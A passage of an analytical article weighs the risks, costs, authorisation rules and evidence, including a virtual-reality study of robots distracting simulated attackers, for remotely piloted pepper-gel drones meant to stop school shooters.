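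Kenneth Trump, who runs a school security firm, thinks the plan assumes a suspect who is easy to see and alone in the corridor. He expects the first moments of an attack to be much more confused. A police reader made the same point in Police1's *Can drones help police stop school shooters?*, noting that the test videos don't show "hallways full of panicked kids". One comment is weak evidence, but the company could test the drones in crowded hallways with adult volunteers.

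### Closed doors, pepper gel and lost connections

The drones can't open a closed door. A lance on the front can break some windows, but not those with ballistic film, according to Blad. Teachers are normally expected to lock their classrooms during a shooting, which protects pupils from an attacker in the corridor, where the drones can still reach him. But if he is already inside a room with the door shut, drones outside can't reach him unless they can get through a window or somebody opens the door. Marston says the massacre in Uvalde, Texas, inspired the system, yet that attacker spent over an hour in classrooms before police went in. Putting a box of drones in every classroom would solve the problem but raise the price considerably, and Deltona has them in several classrooms but not all.

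Pepper gel suits a building better than a fine spray because it travels as a heavy stream and drifts less. But a stream that misses the attacker can hit a pupil behind him, leaving the pupil unable to see and so unable to run. Pepper can also cause serious breathing trouble in people with asthma. The gel may also fail to stop the attacker. Laura Carno, who trains teachers to use firearms in a crisis, told The Washington Times that a killer can go on shooting through distractions, though she thinks any distraction is better than none.

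The drones depend on their connection to Austin. Yona, in *Spicy Solution or Recipe for Disaster?*, says they use the school's Wi-Fi, which hundreds of pupils would also be using to call home during an attack. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) gives their speed in hallways as 50 miles per hour. At that speed, a drone would travel 11 metres during a half-second gap in the video, while the pilot could not see where it was going. No indoor drone has an automatic response to a lost link that is safe above a crowd. A school should therefore ask to see what happens when someone switches off the Wi-Fi mid-flight.

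Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warns that a pupil or another outsider could hack the system. Marston agrees that a hijacked drone would be catastrophic and says the company uses many layers of security, so that one failure doesn't expose the drones. An independent security test would be better evidence than his description.

### Who may authorise force?

The company has given two different answers about who must authorise force. In November 2025, The Washington Times reported that only a sworn school district officer could authorise force against an attacker. By October 2026, according to Police1, Marston had told USA Today that the company would ask local police for permission but would not wait for it in an emergency. The policy may have changed, or the rules may differ between districts.

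If the police don't reply to a request for permission, the pilots go ahead. This leaves the decision to a company employee in another state who is not a police officer and is not accountable to the school's voters. There is a serious argument for not waiting, because the officer who could give permission may be running towards the gunfire, out of radio contact or wounded, and a ten-second call would use up all the time left after launch.

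It would be better for the sheriff and the school board to settle most of the question beforehand in a written agreement. The agreement could always allow the team to send video, sound the siren and flash the lights. It could allow gel only when the pilot and the commander both see the person firing or aiming at somebody on live video. Ramming could require the same, plus a clear space behind the target. Any officer at the school would be able to call the drones off, and the agreement would say what happens if the team can't hear the officer. A private company could still use force without a live order from the police, but only under conditions that the public could read and an investigator could check.

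The agreement should also limit what counts as an emergency. Marston says the drones wouldn't break up a schoolyard fight but could respond if a pupil pulled a knife. Stanley expects the uses to spread, as he says happened with Tasers, which police now often use as a supplement to guns rather than a substitute. Mithril is already developing similar systems for workplaces and places of worship.

It is also unclear who would pay damages for a mistake. The company's insurance covers up to $5 million for each bystander injured by a pepper round or flash grenade, according to The Washington Times. Marston acknowledged in DroneLife (2025) that many questions about liability remained open. An injured pupil might have a claim against the company, the district that approved the drones, or both.

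### What the drones offer the police

Mike Chitwood, the sheriff whose deputies protect Deltona, called the drones "the future" after a demonstration. The school's deputy, Trevor Autrey, told Tampa Bay 28 that the drones could show him where an attacker was, help him get there faster, and distract the attacker while he moved in. The sheriff's office has also practised with the pilots in the school, mostly on communication. Chris Curran, an education professor at the University of Florida, adds that a drone can enter a room before a person has to.

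These are good reasons, but most of them don't require force. A drone that only filmed, flashed and made noise would give Autrey nearly everything he describes, and it would do much less harm if it targeted the wrong person, a mistake Curran himself worries about. Such a drone wouldn't help in a school with no officer on site, where the drones would have to hold the attacker's attention until police arrived. Georgia plans to test the drones in schools with and without officers.

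Cost is the other argument in their favour. Marguerite Roza, who studies education finance at Georgetown University, estimated that they would cost about $20 per pupil per year, compared with $220 for a full-time officer. The actual prices look higher. A company spokesperson quoted Hartman $8 per pupil per month, or $96 a year. Florida's first grant comes to about $186,000 per school, or $103 for each of Deltona's pupils. That bought only partial coverage, though it presumably included hardware that will last for years.

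Kenneth Trump, who has worked as an expert witness in lawsuits after school shootings, would spend the effort on something other than drones. He says the complaints commonly blame human failures in training, procedures and communication, not faulty equipment. People still prop doors open, for example. A school that hasn't fixed its doors should do that first, because a lock is cheaper than a drone and can't injure the wrong person.

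### An experiment with 150 simulated attackers

The best evidence that a machine could distract a school shooter comes from virtual reality. McClurg (2025), in *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality*, asked 150 male students and university staff to play an attacker in a replica of Columbine High School. Each had five minutes to shoot as many simulated people as possible. In most conditions, two autonomous wheeled robots, one per floor, were programmed to get in the way, moving at up to 1.3 times the participant's walking speed.

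The "aggressive" robots raced to where software predicted the attacker would be in five seconds, while the "passive" ones followed five metres behind. Some robots had no deterrent beyond their presence, some had lights and a siren, and some had lights, a siren and smoke. Each condition had 30 participants.

| Condition | Average number of victims | Change from no robot |
|---|---|---|
| No robot | 35.2 | – |
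| Aggressive, no added distraction | 32.1 | −9% |
| Aggressive, lights and siren | 29.2 | −17% |
| Passive, lights, siren and smoke | 24.8 | −30% |
| Aggressive, lights, siren and smoke | 18.8 | −47% |

The 47 per cent reduction is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 30 people per group, the true effect in this simulation was probably between 9 and 24 fewer victims. The average reduction across all the robots, 26 per cent, is less certain because it narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance once McClurg corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

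Smoke accounts for most of the benefit, but Campus Guardian Angel's drones are not reported to carry it. The third row of the table is the closest match to their siren and strobes. A difference of that size from the control group would arise by chance about one time in nine, so the study doesn't show that lights and a siren are enough. Pepper gel also makes it hard to see, so it might work as well as smoke or better, but the study didn't test it. A fast drone may also be harder to ignore than a robot on wheels.

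The simulation left out most of the problems that make the real system risky. Cameras always gave the robots the attacker's position, so they could never chase the wrong person. The robots also had no sensor errors or delays. McClurg counted the attacker's victims but not people the robots might have hurt, and left for later work the questions of whether smoke slows people trying to escape and whether attackers would learn to ignore or destroy the robots. The paper is inconsistent about whether the control group was part of this experiment or came from an earlier one. If it came from the earlier one, differences between the two sets of volunteers could explain some of the effect.

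### Can the school trials show whether the drones work?

Florida plans to count violent incidents at the participating schools, measure response times, and ask pupils, parents and staff whether they feel safer. The surveys are worthwhile because the boxes may reassure some pupils and make others feel they are studying in a war zone. But counting incidents can't show whether the drones stop shootings, because shootings are too rare. Education Week had counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in 2026 by late May, or about 33 a year at that rate. The United States has roughly 100,000 public schools, so nine average schools would have one such shooting about every 300 years, or about every 30 years if their risk were ten times the average.

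The state could learn far more from drills that the company doesn't control. An independent team would choose the time and the starting point, shut some doors, fill the corridors with adult volunteers, and include a plain-clothes officer with a training gun. A third of the drills would have no attacker. The team would record how long the drones took to reach the right person and how often the pilots chose the wrong one or used force in a false alarm. This would give the state a measurement of the risk, although even sixty drills without a wrong choice would be compatible with an error rate of about 5 per cent, which is high for a school.
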